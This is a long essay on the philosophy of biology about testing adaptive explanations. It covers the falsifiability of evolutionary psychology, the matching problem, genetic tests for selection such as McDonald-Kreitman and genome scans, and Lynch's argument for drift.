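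Potochnik objected in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom use an optimality model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. More often they use it to describe the part that selection played, and a model can do that well without passing Orzack and Sober's test. *Adaptationism and Optimality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes work on fig wasps by Herre, Machado and West, who argued that researchers must test a model's assumptions before concluding anything from its success or failure.

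Zhang doubted that the overall count was worth having, and compared it to knowing the center of gravity of all the socks on Earth. That seems too harsh, because a biologist deciding which explanation of a new trait to investigate first would like to know how often selection turns out to be sufficient. But there are strong objections to a single score for the whole of life. A count confined to something like sex ratios in parasitic wasps would avoid many of them, but its results wouldn't apply to traits such as chins. Biologists can also compare rival explanations of a particular trait without any count.

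### What the question leaves out

Lloyd (2015), in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, thought that the problem starts before any test, with the question biologists ask. A methodological adaptationist asks, "What is the function of this trait?" Every direct answer has the form "Its function is such-and-such". Replies such as "It has no function" or "It is a side effect of something else" reject the question instead of answering it. Lloyd preferred to ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait's form and distribution. Possible answers include adaptation, drift, ancestry, development and links to other traits, and a biologist may combine several.

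Lloyd's main example was the female orgasm. In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that it is a byproduct of selection on males, much as male nipples are a byproduct of selection on females. The two sexes begin with the same embryonic tissues, which selection shaped for orgasm in men. Symons gave a chapter of evidence for his proposal, which Gould later defended. The psychologist Donald Dewsbury objected that such things "need to be studied, not asserted or denied a priori". Paul Andrews and two colleagues wrote in 2002 that Gould might be right, but that to show the trait is a byproduct, researchers would first have to look for special design and fail to find it.

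Lloyd replied that these critics had overlooked the evidence because they treated a byproduct as whatever remains when adaptive hypotheses fail. A byproduct hypothesis makes its own predictions, and evidence that bears them out supports it. Like Mayr's rule, the demand that biologists first reject the adaptive hypotheses has no stopping point. It also assumes that adaptation and its alternatives exclude each other, when selection and a developmental constraint may both have shaped the same trait.

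Adaptationists answer that they assume a function only temporarily. Godfrey-Smith reported a version of this argument in which looking for good design is especially useful when constraints are hard to detect. A biologist works out the best design, and if the animal departs from it, the difference is a clue to what the constraints were. In *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, Bausman replied to Lloyd that her general criticism is an artefact of a framework that describes a research program only by its questions and the causes it considers. As his title suggests, it also matters where an investigation starts and what it turns to next.

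Lloyd did not object to considering adaptation first, as long as the biologist asks whether the trait has a function instead of what its function is. In practice, a careful adaptationist who gives up after a few adaptive hypotheses fail would do much the same work in much the same order. The main disagreement is over whether a biologist may accept a byproduct explanation on its own evidence while some adaptive hypotheses remain untested. On the likelihood view, the biologist may do so if the evidence is more probable under the byproduct explanation than under the adaptive ones proposed. But Andrews and his colleagues were right that someone has to work out what those adaptive hypotheses predict.

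### Histories that leave the same evidence

A biologist may consider every rival hypothesis and still be unable to choose, because the evidence does not discriminate between them. The philosopher Patrick Forber called this problem contrast failure in a 2009 article on the spandrels paper. When it occurs, the likelihood ratio of the hypotheses is close to 1.

In 1977 the geneticist John Gillespie showed that a model with selection and a model without it can predict exactly the same distribution of variants in a sample. Even a perfect match with that distribution would therefore be no reason to believe in selection.

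Different histories can also produce the same trait, and studying the finished trait cannot show which one occurred. Sewall Wright imagined a species divided into small, partly isolated groups. To reach a better form, the animals would first have to pass through a worse one, which selection opposes. Drift happens to carry one small group through the worse form, selection then improves the group further, and migrants spread the new form to the other groups. A single large population that already contained the better form would reach the same result by selection alone.

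Contrast failure depends on the available evidence. Barash could have resolved his by presenting a stuffed male to a few more birds. Wright's two histories might leave different traces in other genes, or in how the species is divided today. For many extinct animals, the evidence needed to decide between two explanations no longer exists. A biologist should then report that both remain possible, even if one makes a better story.

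### Untestable appeals to constraint and chance

This argument applies equally to explanations that leave selection out. Orzack and Sober remarked that nonadaptive just-so stories are as easy to construct as adaptive ones. They concluded that if adaptationism is untestable, so is pluralism, the view that several forces contributed significantly to evolution.

A biologist puzzled by a trait can say that the population must once have been very small and that the trait spread by chance. Without a date or a size for that population, no observation could count against this explanation. The claim that development does not allow anything better is no easier to test unless someone specifies what development does allow. Byproduct explanations are as easy to invent as adaptive ones, since an animal has many other features that might have produced the trait as a side effect, and some will look plausible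 by coincidence.

Claims that a trait is a byproduct or the result of a constraint become testable in the same way as adaptive claims, by ruling something out. If one trait is a byproduct of another, changing the second should change the first. If a constraint ties two parts together, breeders should find it hard to change one without the other. Guppies' brains changed relative to their bodies in two generations, which counts against a rigid tie between the two. Although they were defending adaptationism, the biologists Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman gave a fair warning in 1993 that even a measured genetic link between two traits does not explain either of them, because selection may be maintaining both.

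Gould and Lewontin did not always meet this standard themselves. They suggested that the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* shrank as a side effect of growth but reported no test of this, so in 1979 it was also a conjecture.

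## Whether adaptive hypotheses about human behavior have ever been refuted

Hamilton's sex-ratio formula was badly wrong for some wasps, so adaptive hypotheses about animals can clearly fail. Critics of evolutionary psychology often say that hypotheses about the human mind never fail, because their authors can explain any result. In January 2026, Costello and colleagues responded in *American Psychologist* with examples of failed hypotheses from their own field. Costello called the charge of unfalsifiability a "zombie idea" in a news report on the paper, Kara-Yakoubian's *Evolutionary psychology is unfalsifiable?* (2026).

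The paper cites a 2016 survey to show how common the charge is. Peter Jonason and David Schmitt asked 111 academics to rate criticisms of evolutionary psychology on a five-point scale. The statement that its theories are unfalsifiable averaged 2.89, and the statement that its assumptions are untestable averaged 2.91. Costello and colleagues find these figures worrying, but if the scale ran from 1 to 5, both averages were close to the neutral midpoint of 3. Ratings of the first statement had a standard deviation of 1.23, so some of the academics must have accepted the charge and others rejected it.

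### What counts as a failure

Costello and colleagues hold that a failed prediction falsifies a hypothesis only if the prediction must be true for the hypothesis to be true. They apply this standard to the hypothesis that disgust evolved to protect people from disease. If harmless things disgusted people as much as likely sources of infection do, that would count heavily against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also suggests that people might be able to smell sickness on others, and there is some experimental evidence that they can. If they could not, disgust might still protect them in other ways, so Costello and colleagues think the smell experiment could support the hypothesis but could not have refuted it.

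If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more probable, the opposite result must make it at least slightly less probable. A researcher who counts successful optional predictions in a hypothesis's favor should therefore count failed ones against it.

The paper uses "falsified" when an observation directly contradicts a hypothesis's predictions, and "refuted" when a wider body of evidence has made the hypothesis hard to believe. It describes its examples as falsified, "or at least soundly refuted".

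It also sorts the claims of evolutionary psychologists into four levels. Evolution by natural selection is the top level. The second consists of "middle-level" theories about one area of life, such as Robert Trivers's 1972 theory of how much each parent invests in its young. The third consists of specific hypotheses drawn from these theories. One drawn from Trivers's is that the sex that invests more will be choosier about mates, while the other sex competes for access to it. The lowest level consists of predictions about what researchers will observe, for example that women will want more time than men before deciding to have sex with someone.

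A failed prediction can sometimes refute the more general theory it was derived from. In Mormon crickets, red phalaropes and some pipefish and seahorses, males invest more in the young than females do. Trivers's theory implies that in these species males should be choosier about mates and females should compete for them, and biologists found both. Costello and colleagues write that the opposite result would have refuted the theory.

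This was a good test because it used species in which the usual sex roles are reversed. When predictions about people fail, the failures are easier to excuse. One prediction is that women should leave husbands who fail to provide, but the evidence for this is less consistent across cultures than the evidence that women prefer good providers. Costello and colleagues point out that some countries' laws stop women from divorcing, and that some wives stay because they fear violence. Both explanations are reasonable, and researchers could test the first by comparing divorce rates before and after a change in the law.

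### Rape and the lack of mates

Costello and colleagues examine two hypotheses in detail besides the claim that women's taste in men shifts around ovulation, which large replications mostly failed to support. The first, proposed by Randy Thornhill and Nancy Thornhill in the early 1980s, is that men have an evolved mechanism that makes them readier to commit rape when they lack other opportunities to reproduce. It predicts that men with little money or status, and men with little sexual access to women, will commit rape more often than other men.

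In 1996 Martin Lalumière and his colleagues tested the prediction that men who have less success with women are more likely to use force to have sex. They asked 156 heterosexual young men whether they had ever used physical force to have sex with an unwilling woman. Separately, they asked about the men's success with women, their sexual histories and how much they expected to earn compared with their peers. Contrary to the prediction, men who reported more success with women were more likely to report having used force. Neither expected earnings nor parents' income was related to the use of force.

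A second study with similar methods, published in 1998, reached the same result. A third, from 2000, sampled the general population in Canada and found that having had many partners in adolescence was one of the strongest predictors of sexual coercion.

Early support for the hypothesis came from the fact that men convicted of rape tend to be poor. But women may be more reluctant to report powerful men, who can retaliate or use their money to escape punishment, so conviction data may overstate the share of rapists who are poor.

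Costello and colleagues add weaker evidence about incels, men who build an identity around their failure to find partners. In one survey, 13.6 percent of incels reported some willingness to rape if they could get away with it, while estimates for men in general range from 19 to 35 percent. These figures come from different surveys, and incels who know that the public suspects them of violence may answer guardedly.

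The three main studies are also limited because they compared different men, while the hypothesis is about how a man's behavior depends on his circumstances. A strong interest in casual sex might lead a man both to find more willing partners and to force unwilling ones, which could hide a smaller effect of deprivation. Following the same men for several years would be a better test. Still, supporters of the hypothesis had predicted differences between men, and the studies found differences in the opposite direction.

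The failure did not discredit every evolutionary explanation of rape. When Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer presented the hypothesis again in their book *A Natural History of Rape*, they also considered whether rape is a byproduct of other features of male sexuality. The questionnaires do not count against that explanation.

### Uncles and their nephews

The other hypothesis came from E. O. Wilson, who suggested in 1975 that genes associated with male homosexuality could persist if homosexual men helped their relatives have more children. The relatives would carry some of the same genes and pass them on.

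The help would have to be very effective. A man passes half his genes to each child and shares, on average, a quarter of them with a full sibling's child. To make up for forgoing two children, he therefore needs four nieces or nephews who would not have been born, or would not have survived, without his help (2 × 1/2 = 4 × 1/4).

Researchers found somewhat more generosity toward nieces and nephews among Samoa's fa'afafine, who are male at birth, attracted to men and usually feminine in manner, and among the muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico. They found no such difference among a similar group in the Urak Lawoi, a people of southern Thailand. In Canada, Japan, Spain, the United States and the United Kingdom, gay men did not report investing more in their relatives' children than straight men did. In a 2001 study, David Bobrow and Michael Bailey found that gay men gave their siblings less money than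 straight men did.

A defender could answer that families in some countries reject their gay sons, leaving them little reason to be generous. If that were the explanation, gay men whose families accept them should help more than straight men do. Costello and colleagues accept that rejection is possible but say that nobody has produced strong evidence of an adaptation for generosity in gay men.

Even the Samoan findings fall far short of what the arithmetic requires, because they show a greater readiness to help, not four more surviving children. The requirement may be too strict, though. Costello and colleagues mention in a footnote that families in many societies arranged marriages, so men attracted to men often had children anyway. These men would have needed to give less help to make up for the children they didn't have. But selection against the genes would also have been weaker, leaving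 less for Wilson's hypothesis to explain.

The leading replacement hypothesis is that genes contributing to homosexuality in men also lead women who carry them to have more children, which could offset men with the genes having fewer. Costello and colleagues present this as a case of one evolutionary hypothesis replacing another. But if the new hypothesis is right, homosexuality in men is a byproduct, because selection favored the genes for their effects in women. So at least once, researchers who gave up an adaptive explanation of a trait turned to the kind of alternative that Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of ignoring. The new hypothesis could also be refuted, since it implies that gay men's female relatives should have more children than other women.

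These two cases show that adaptive hypotheses about people can fail and that evolutionary psychologists sometimes admit it. They do not show how often this happens, because Costello and colleagues searched the literature for clear failures and picked some of the most convincing.

### When a revision counts as progress

Neither failure damaged parental investment theory, let alone natural selection. Costello and colleagues accept this and defend it with the work of Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science. Lakatos thought that scientists work within research programs, each with a core of assumptions that its members protect. When a prediction fails, they change an assumption in the "protective belt", his term for the less central assumptions around the core.

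Astronomers did this in the nineteenth century when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune near there. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but nobody ever found one.

Lakatos's criterion separates these cases. A revision is progress if it predicts something new and at least some of its new predictions succeed. A research program is degenerating if its revisions only accommodate results that are already known. Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists replace one failed story with another. By Lakatos's criterion, a replacement is legitimate if it later passes a test it could have failed.

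Costello and colleagues give an example from research on how people undermine romantic rivals. In 1990 David Buss and Lisa Dedden predicted that spreading rumors of a rival's promiscuity would work in every kind of competition for mates, because such rumors raise fears of infidelity. In 1996 Schmitt and Buss found that the rumors worked for women competing over a long-term partner, but if a man wanted a brief affair, a rumor could make the rival more attractive to him by suggesting that she was available.

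Whether this was progress depends on the order of events. Buss and Schmitt had published a theory distinguishing long-term from short-term mating in 1993, before the second study. If they used it to predict that the rumors would backfire in short-term competition, they made a risky prediction that proved correct. If they brought it in to explain results they already had, it was a replacement of the kind Gould and Lewontin described. Costello and colleagues present the case as a success but name no further successful prediction from the revised version. The distinction could also explain either result if a researcher decided afterwards which kind of relationship people had in mind.

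A study of women's backs is a better example of a new prediction. Pregnancy moves a woman's center of mass forward, which strains her lower spine, and a suitable curve in the spine reduces the strain. In 2015, David Lewis and his colleagues reasoned that selection should have led men to find such a curve attractive. They took the best angle, 45.5 degrees, from the orthopedic literature, altered the curve in images of women, and asked men to rate the women's attractiveness. Men gave the highest ratings to curves close to 45.5 degrees.

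The men could have preferred some other angle, so the hypothesis passed a real test. But a healthy angle may also be common, and people might like what they are used to seeing. A researcher could separate the two explanations by studying men who usually see a different curve.

Researchers also have to be willing to conclude that a hypothesis has failed. *Two Cheers For Falsification* argues that this is hard in evolutionary psychology, the field of its author, McCullough. Scientists can usually find some weakness in the methods of a study that contradicts them, and evolutionary psychologists have especially strong faith in their theory because natural selection is so well supported. This is a reason for caution about Lakatos's protective belt, because the excellent evidence for natural selection does not support any particular claim about rumors or rape.

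### The same criterion applied to rivals

Costello and colleagues apply the criterion to a rival account, social role theory, which explains many psychological differences between men and women by the different work that societies give them and the resulting beliefs about the sexes. Its supporters predicted that these differences would shrink as countries became more equal. Schmitt found in 2005 that the difference in openness to casual sex was largest in the most egalitarian countries, and other researchers reported similar patterns in personality and choice of occupation. Some scholars responded that egalitarian countries may have stronger gender stereotypes. Costello and colleagues object that these revisions have produced no new testable predictions.

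This is a fair use of Lakatos, but it applies to both sides. Evolutionary psychologists explain the pattern by saying that people with more freedom and wealth can express their natural preferences more fully. But they could also have explained a shrinking of the differences, because they expect evolved minds to respond to their surroundings.

The psychologist David Geary turned the explanation into a prediction in a commentary on the paper, *Biological and cultural influences on the expression of sex differences* (2026). He expects many sex differences to grow as disease, poor nutrition and serious social conflict decline and personal freedom increases. Men gain about twice as much height as women when living conditions improve, which fits the prediction. The prediction would be stronger if it named the differences that should grow and those that should not, because "many" could still be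 true if a good number of them failed to grow.

### The assumption between the levels

In the other commentary, *Components of evolutionary psychology are falsifiable*, Moore (2025), a critic, agreed that parts of the theory can be tested but objected that Lakatos's framework protects its core assumptions. He also argued that falsifiability is not enough to make a theory good. In his view, natural selection only affects which traits become common, while development builds them in each individual. He concluded that developmental explanations will always be more useful than evolutionary ones, which will often be superfluous.

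Costello's team replied in *Beyond falsifiability* (2026) that both commentators had accepted the team's main point. The team agreed with Moore that a good theory needs more than falsifiability, and argued that its own theory has other strengths, including a record of leading researchers to new discoveries.

Evolutionary explanation is still needed despite Moore's point about development, because a full account of how a child comes to fear snakes would not explain why human development produces that fear so readily. His point about the core is stronger, but it depends on what the core is. Few psychologists doubt natural selection, but many doubt that it gave people a large set of specialized mental mechanisms, and that claim does not have its own level among the four.

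In *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (2023), Nettle and Scott-Phillips list five commitments of the best-known form of evolutionary psychology, which began with Cosmides and Tooby. The first three, which nearly all psychologists accept, are that behavior comes from psychological mechanisms, that these mechanisms respond to the environment, and that they do something useful for the organism. The fourth is that researchers should assume, at least at first, that many mechanisms are very good solutions to problems our ancestors faced. The fifth is that each mechanism is specialized, for example in detecting cheats or choosing mates, and that genes directly specify a core set of these specializations.

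Nettle and Scott-Phillips call the assumption that mechanisms match problems a gambit, which researchers should revise if it stops producing discoveries. They also describe serious alternatives, including one from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. She accepts that people inherit a "starter kit" that includes an interest in faces and voices and a general ability to learn by association. But she thinks children learn from other people some abilities that evolutionary psychologists consider inherited, such as working out what someone else is thinking.

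The failure of the rape hypothesis does little to resolve this disagreement, because it removed one proposed mechanism and supporters of specialization can propose others. Counting refuted hypotheses won't settle it either unless someone specifies how many failures, and of what kind, would make the gambit a bad one.

### Doubts about the past

Some critics who call an adaptive hypothesis "unfalsifiable" may instead doubt whether anyone can confirm its claim about the past. Conway and Schaller (2002) argued in *On the Verifiability of Evolutionary Psychological Theories* that this is people's real doubt.

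Their example is the age difference between mates. One theory is that selection favored men who looked for fertile women and women who looked for men with resources. Another is that men hold the dominant positions in society, so they look for wives who will fill subordinate roles, while women look for men who can provide what women cannot easily get for themselves. Both theories predict that men will prefer younger partners and women older ones. Finding this difference therefore does little to favor either theory over the other, though both would fail equally if researchers did not find it.

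Conway and Schaller also explain that if men and women had the same preferences, it would be false that ancestral conditions had produced a difference between them. The conditions might still have existed, and no questionnaire can show that they did not, but the adaptive hypothesis is true only if they had that effect.

Conway and Schaller use a simple calculation to show why a successful test supports a claim about the evolutionary past less than a claim about how the mind works now. A reader first judges whether the data support the hypothesis. If the reader scores the fit at 0.7 and the plausibility of other explanations at 0.1, confidence is 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.63. The reader then judges in the same way whether the hypothesis supports a particular theory of how the mind works now. With the same scores, confidence falls to 0.63², or about 0.40. Most psychological theories involve only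 these two judgments. An evolutionary theory adds a claim about how the mind came to work that way, and a third judgment with the same scores lowers confidence to 0.63³, or about 0.25.

The scores are invented and measure how persuaded someone would be, rather than the probability that a theory is true. Conway and Schaller think other explanations are usually harder to rule out for the distant past. If those explanations had a plausibility of 0.5 at the last step, the final figure would be about 0.14. Social theories that include a historical account have the same problem, though the history is usually more recent and left more evidence.

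### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith went further in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019). She argued that evolutionary psychologists cannot establish the claim about the past, a difficulty she called the matching problem, and that their discipline is therefore impossible in its present form.

She says that to explain a present behavior by selection in the Stone Age, researchers must show that the mechanism behind it does what an ancestral mechanism was selected for, and does so because it descends from that mechanism. They must also work out which ancestral mechanism corresponds to which present one. Similarity is not enough to show descent, because people in each generation might develop similar mechanisms from similar experiences.

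Reading shows how this could happen. Skilled reading is complex and useful, but writing is far too recent for the ability to have evolved by natural selection. The anthropologist Edward Hagen, who disagrees with Smith, extends her example in ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*. He imagines a world in which everyone can read and nobody remembers a time when people could not. Psychologists there might well conclude, wrongly, that reading is an adaptation.

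Smith sees a further problem in deciding what to match (*Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible*, ProSocial World, 2020). Escaping predators could be one problem with one mechanism, or many smaller problems with a mechanism for each. Researchers also need a way to say that a present behavior is the same kind as an ancestral one. Having the same effects is not enough, because different mechanisms can produce the same effect. If researchers say that the two behaviors have the same evolved function, they assume what they are trying to prove. They also cannot appeal to a shared mechanism if they can identify it only by the behavior.

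Smith denies that she is asking more of psychologists than of biologists. Biologists can experiment on animals, compare close relatives and study fossils. She thinks these methods are mostly unavailable for studying the human mind, because the experiments would be unethical or impossible, our closest living relatives are not close enough, and thoughts leave no clear fossils. *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (2024) extends her argument to evolutionary explanations of mental disorders.

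Hagen's best reply uses another of Smith's own examples. Smith accepts that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because it occurs throughout the mammals and also in birds. Our Stone Age ancestors belonged to the same family tree, so even without fossil evidence we can infer that they almost certainly blinked too. The same method can work for other traits that humans share with their relatives, such as attachment between mothers and infants. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, though Hagen admits that evolutionary psychologists probably compare species too little.

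He also admits that traits found only in humans, such as language, are harder cases. For these he relies, as Holcomb did, on inference to the best explanation, which does not require direct evidence for every part of a hypothesis. He adds that Smith's requirement gives an adaptive hypothesis one more way to fail. Both points are reasonable, but a requirement that nobody can check cannot be used to refute a hypothesis, and successful predictions about living people may be consistent with several evolutionary histories.

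Costello and colleagues answer Smith that other historical sciences, such as cosmology and geology, also study a past no one can visit, but their theories predict what we should find today. They call the features of the human mind "living fossils". This argument answers anyone who thinks all claims about the past are untestable, but it doesn't show whether a particular feature of the mind preserves enough evidence to distinguish selection from learning, which is what Smith doubts.

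Nettle and Scott-Phillips think Smith has mistaken the goal of evolutionary psychology, which they say is to find out how the mind works now, using ideas about function as a guide. They therefore call the missing evidence about extinct humans a "red herring". They add that the assumptions about ancestral life are mostly uncontroversial, for example that there were two sexes, dangerous animals and other people to cooperate with.

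This defends the search for mechanisms, as Mayr's examples from physiology did, but it gives up the claim Smith was mainly attacking, that selection favored those mechanisms for particular functions. Costello and colleagues do want to make that claim. They write that an experiment on a mechanism does not directly test whether it evolved by selection, and they ask for several other kinds of evidence, including comparisons across species and cultures.

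### What would settle it

Both sides now agree that specific predictions about human behavior can fail. Learning whether evolutionary psychologists respond to failure with better hypotheses or just with new ones would require following a large set of hypotheses from the start. The researchers proposing each hypothesis would record what they expected, which result would count against it and what they would then give up. After a failure, others could check whether the revised hypothesis made any new predictions and whether those were correct. Mathematical models would help, as Costello and colleagues themselves recommend, because the meaning of a verbal hypothesis can shift between the prediction and the result.

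Testing the claim about specialized mechanisms requires cases where it and rival accounts, such as Heyes's, predict different results. If children learn to work out other people's thoughts much as they learn to read, the ability should depend heavily on how adults teach them. If it develops about equally well wherever children grow up among other people, however differently adults teach them, the case for an inherited mechanism becomes stronger.

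Neither kind of study would show that selection favored the mechanism in the past. Comparisons between species can supply some evidence of past selection for traits we share with other animals. For traits found only in humans, Hagen looked to the genome, which can carry traces of such selection, though he thought the genetic evidence on language was still only suggestive.

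## Whether genetic and experimental evidence can separate adaptation from byproduct and chance

When Gould and Lewontin wrote in 1979, nobody had compared the full DNA sequence of a gene across many members of one species. Lewontin's doctoral student Martin Kreitman did so in 1983, sequencing 11 copies of Adh, a fruit-fly gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. According to Holsinger (2023), in *Detecting selection on nucleotide polymorphisms*, the DNA variation Kreitman found should have included nine or ten changes to the enzyme if such changes made no difference to the flies, but it included only one. Selection had apparently removed the others because they were harmful.

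So DNA can carry traces of past selection. But this was selection against change, and an adaptive hypothesis needs evidence that selection favored something new.

### Counting changes in a fruit-fly gene

A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid in a protein. Several triplets specify the same amino acid, so some mutations change the DNA without changing the protein. Biologists call these mutations "synonymous" and use "replacement" for a mutation that changes an amino acid.

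In *Adaptive Protein Evolution at the Adh Locus in Drosophila*, McDonald and Kreitman (1991) used synonymous changes as a control for replacements. They sequenced Adh in several flies from each of three related species. They classified each change as synonymous or a replacement, and as either a polymorphism, which varies within a species, or a fixed difference between species.

If replacements make no difference to the flies, both kinds of change spread or disappear by drift, and the ratio of replacements to synonymous changes should be the same among fixed differences as among polymorphisms. Very harmful replacements hardly affect this, because selection removes them before they show up in either count. Beneficial replacements raise the ratio among fixed differences, because they spread so quickly that biologists seldom observe them as polymorphisms, but each leaves a lasting difference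 between species.

| | Replacement | Synonymous | Share that are replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between species | 7 | 17 | 29% |
| Polymorphisms within species | 2 | 42 | 5% |

These counts come from a Macmillan textbook table that cites the 1991 paper. McDonald later gave 43 synonymous polymorphisms instead of 42 in the Handbook of Biological Statistics' *Fisher's exact test of independence*. With either number, a table this lopsided has a probability of about 0.7 percent if the two ratios are really equal.

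At the ratio found within species, 17 synonymous fixed differences should come with about 0.8 replacements (17 × 2/42). There were seven, about six more than expected, and McDonald and Kreitman suggested that selection had favored the extra ones. Smith and Eyre-Walker later extended this reasoning in *Adaptive protein evolution in Drosophila* (2002) and estimated that selection had fixed 45 percent of all amino-acid changes between two fruit-fly species.

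The test does not always find adaptation. Mitochondrial genes, including human ones, often have an excess of replacement polymorphisms rather than of fixed replacements. *Methods to Detect Selection in Populations with Applications to the Human* (Kreitman, 2000) took this as a sign of mildly harmful mutations, which persist for a while but seldom become fixed.

A positive result could also arise because selection acts on the synonymous changes too, making them an unreliable control. Or, if the species was once much smaller, drift could have fixed slightly harmful replacements that selection keeps out of today's larger population. This would leave the same surplus without any adaptation. Comparing two kinds of site within one gene removes many effects of population history, but not this one, because population size affects slightly harmful mutations differently from neutral ones.

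Even if selection produced the surplus, the test cannot identify which replacements it favored, or why. The counts would be the same whether selection favored enzymes that coped better with alcohol in the rotting fruit where fruit flies breed, or enzymes that worked better in the cold. Kreitman describes a similar case in the protamines, proteins found in sperm, which have a surplus of fixed replacements in the human lineage. Researchers suggested that competition between males' sperm was responsible, but a commentary on their paper offered a different explanation.

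### Plausible stories about genes that were never selected

Biologists can also search whole genomes for recent selection. In a selective sweep, a beneficial mutation spreads quickly and takes the neighboring DNA with it. Afterwards, most of the population has the same stretch of chromosome, and many of the differences within it are new and rare. Researchers scan for sweeps to find candidate genes, then look up what those genes do. If a species recently moved north and the candidates include genes for cold tolerance, the scan seems to have worked.

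Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, tried this procedure on simulated genomes that had never experienced selection. They generated 100 data sets, each with 40 fruit-fly X chromosomes on which mutations spread or vanished by chance alone. They based the population's history on one inferred earlier for flies in the Netherlands, including a recent crash in numbers. Then they ran a widely used scanning program at 10,000 points along the chromosomes, kept the top-scoring 0.5 percent, and looked up which real fly genes lie at or near those positions. They found an average of 43 candidate genes per data set.

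Standard software then checked whether genes with any particular function were unusually common among the candidates. In 77 of the 100 data sets, at least one functional category was statistically significant, and 16 had more than ten significant categories.

Pavlidis and his co-authors also took the three highest-scoring genes from the first data set and searched the literature for reasons selection might have favored them when flies spread from Africa to Europe. They found reasons based on real experiments for all three, even though there had been no selection. One gene responds to starvation and to light, and both food and day length might have differed in Europe. Another interacts with two genes that earlier studies had reported as targets of selection. The third is involved in immunity.

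Part of the reason is that genes with related functions often sit close together, so one chance fluctuation can flag several of them. Long genes are also more likely to contain a flagged point. The software contributed too, since it found a significant category in 34 percent of random lists of 50 genes. Even with a milder population crash, 85 percent of simulations produced at least one significant category.

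The simulations show that a sensible story about a gene is poor evidence that selection acted on it, because researchers can find such a story about as easily when it did not. They do not show that the candidates in any real study are false positives. A scan with a stricter threshold might also do better, since keeping the top 0.5 percent guarantees a list of candidates whether or not selection occurred. Pavlidis and colleagues recommended choosing candidate genes from experiments first, and then checking whether a scan also identifies them.

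Some researchers do report when their candidate genes show no clear pattern of shared function. *Conservation Units for Anadromous Arctic Char (Salvelinus alpinus) in the Canadian Arctic* reports 2,634 candidate genes from genome scans of a migratory fish, only about a fifth of them found by more than one method. At first, 89 functional categories looked unusually common among the candidates, but none did after the researchers corrected for the number of categories they had tested.

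### From gene to trait to survival

In 2011 the biologists Rowan Barrett and Hopi Hoekstra warned that geneticists risked repeating the mistakes that Gould and Lewontin had criticized. Geneticists were calling a gene variant adaptive if it affected a trait that seemed useful, or if the DNA around it showed signs of selection. Barrett and Hoekstra wanted evidence both that the variant changes a trait and that this change helps its bearers survive or reproduce.

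Among Soay sheep, a wild breed in Scotland, dark sheep have become rarer, though one might reasonably guess the opposite from their size. They are larger than pale sheep, and larger sheep generally do better. The gene for coat color lies near other DNA that affects size and fitness in opposite directions. Sheep with two copies of the dark variant are large but have lower fitness than sheep with one copy, even though the two look the same.

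Researchers have come close to completing the chain of evidence for deer mice in the Sand Hills of Nebraska, where both the soil and the mice are pale. By 2011 they had traced the pale coat to a gene called Agouti and found signs of recent selection there. Barrett and Hoekstra pointed out that nobody had directly shown that camouflage, the obvious explanation, was the cause of this selection. The mutation might also have another effect that selection favored.

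Hoekstra's laboratory had already put out plasticine mice on pale and dark soil, and predators more often attacked the ones that stood out. Plasticine mice have no metabolism or immune system, so this difference had to come from their color. In 2019 Barrett, Hoekstra and their colleagues reported releasing live pale and dark mice into enclosures on both kinds of soil. The mice that matched the soil survived better. Survival was also linked to a mutation in the Agouti gene, and when the team put that mutation into laboratory mice, their coats became lighter.

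Any of these results could have counted against adaptation. The experiments measured selection in the present, so the claim about the past also assumes that predators hunted by sight when the pale mice evolved. That is a much smaller assumption than the ones Barash needed for his bluebirds.

A similar experiment on stickleback fish had a more complicated result. Marine sticklebacks have armor made of bony plates, and populations that moved into fresh water have repeatedly lost much of it through changes in one gene. Barrett and two colleagues put marine fish carrying both variants of the gene into freshwater ponds. As expected, the low-armor variant became more common after the young fish had grown their plates. But it had become less common before that, when their armor was still incomplete. The variant, or something close to it on the chromosome, must therefore also affect survival in another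 way.

### Lynch's case for drift

The geneticist Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that much of the structure of genomes needs no adaptive explanation. One of his examples was introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt a gene and that the cell has to cut out before it makes the protein. Animals have many introns and bacteria have very few. Because cells can join the remaining pieces in different ways to make several proteins from one gene, someone might conclude that complex animals evolved introns for this purpose.

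Lynch started from the harm an intron does. The cell needs certain DNA letters to recognize where to cut the intron out, and a mutation in one of them can disable the gene. If there are 25 such letters, each with a one in 100 million chance of mutating per generation, the intron's disadvantage is s = 25/100,000,000, or 0.00000025. In a population of 10,000, Ns (population size times s) is 0.0025, so selection barely affects whether the intron spreads. In a population of 100 million, Ns is 25, and selection will almost certainly remove it. These are round figures, and the contrast is smaller for microbes with low mutation rates.

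Large animals tend to have small populations. On one account, selection in these populations was too weak to stop introns from accumulating, and some introns later proved useful. Introns would then be much like the spandrels of St. Mark's, which arose as a byproduct of the dome's design and were later used for decoration.

Lynch's explanation also predicts that species with smaller long-term populations should have more introns and other slightly harmful DNA. He and John Conery reported this pattern in 2003. In 2010 Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland objected that the species in the comparison were not independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, related species may share a trait because they inherited it from the same ancestor, so counting each one separately exaggerates the evidence. The pattern disappeared when Whitney and Garland allowed for shared ancestry, though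 Lynch disputed their statistics.

Lynch's calculation does not depend on that comparison. It shows that drift is a serious alternative explanation for any feature with a tiny effect on survival, so biologists who call such a feature an adaptation should show that selection was strong enough to outweigh drift. The calculation has little bearing on the coats of deer mice, where the effect on survival was large enough to measure in a single experiment.

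### Three explanations of the female orgasm

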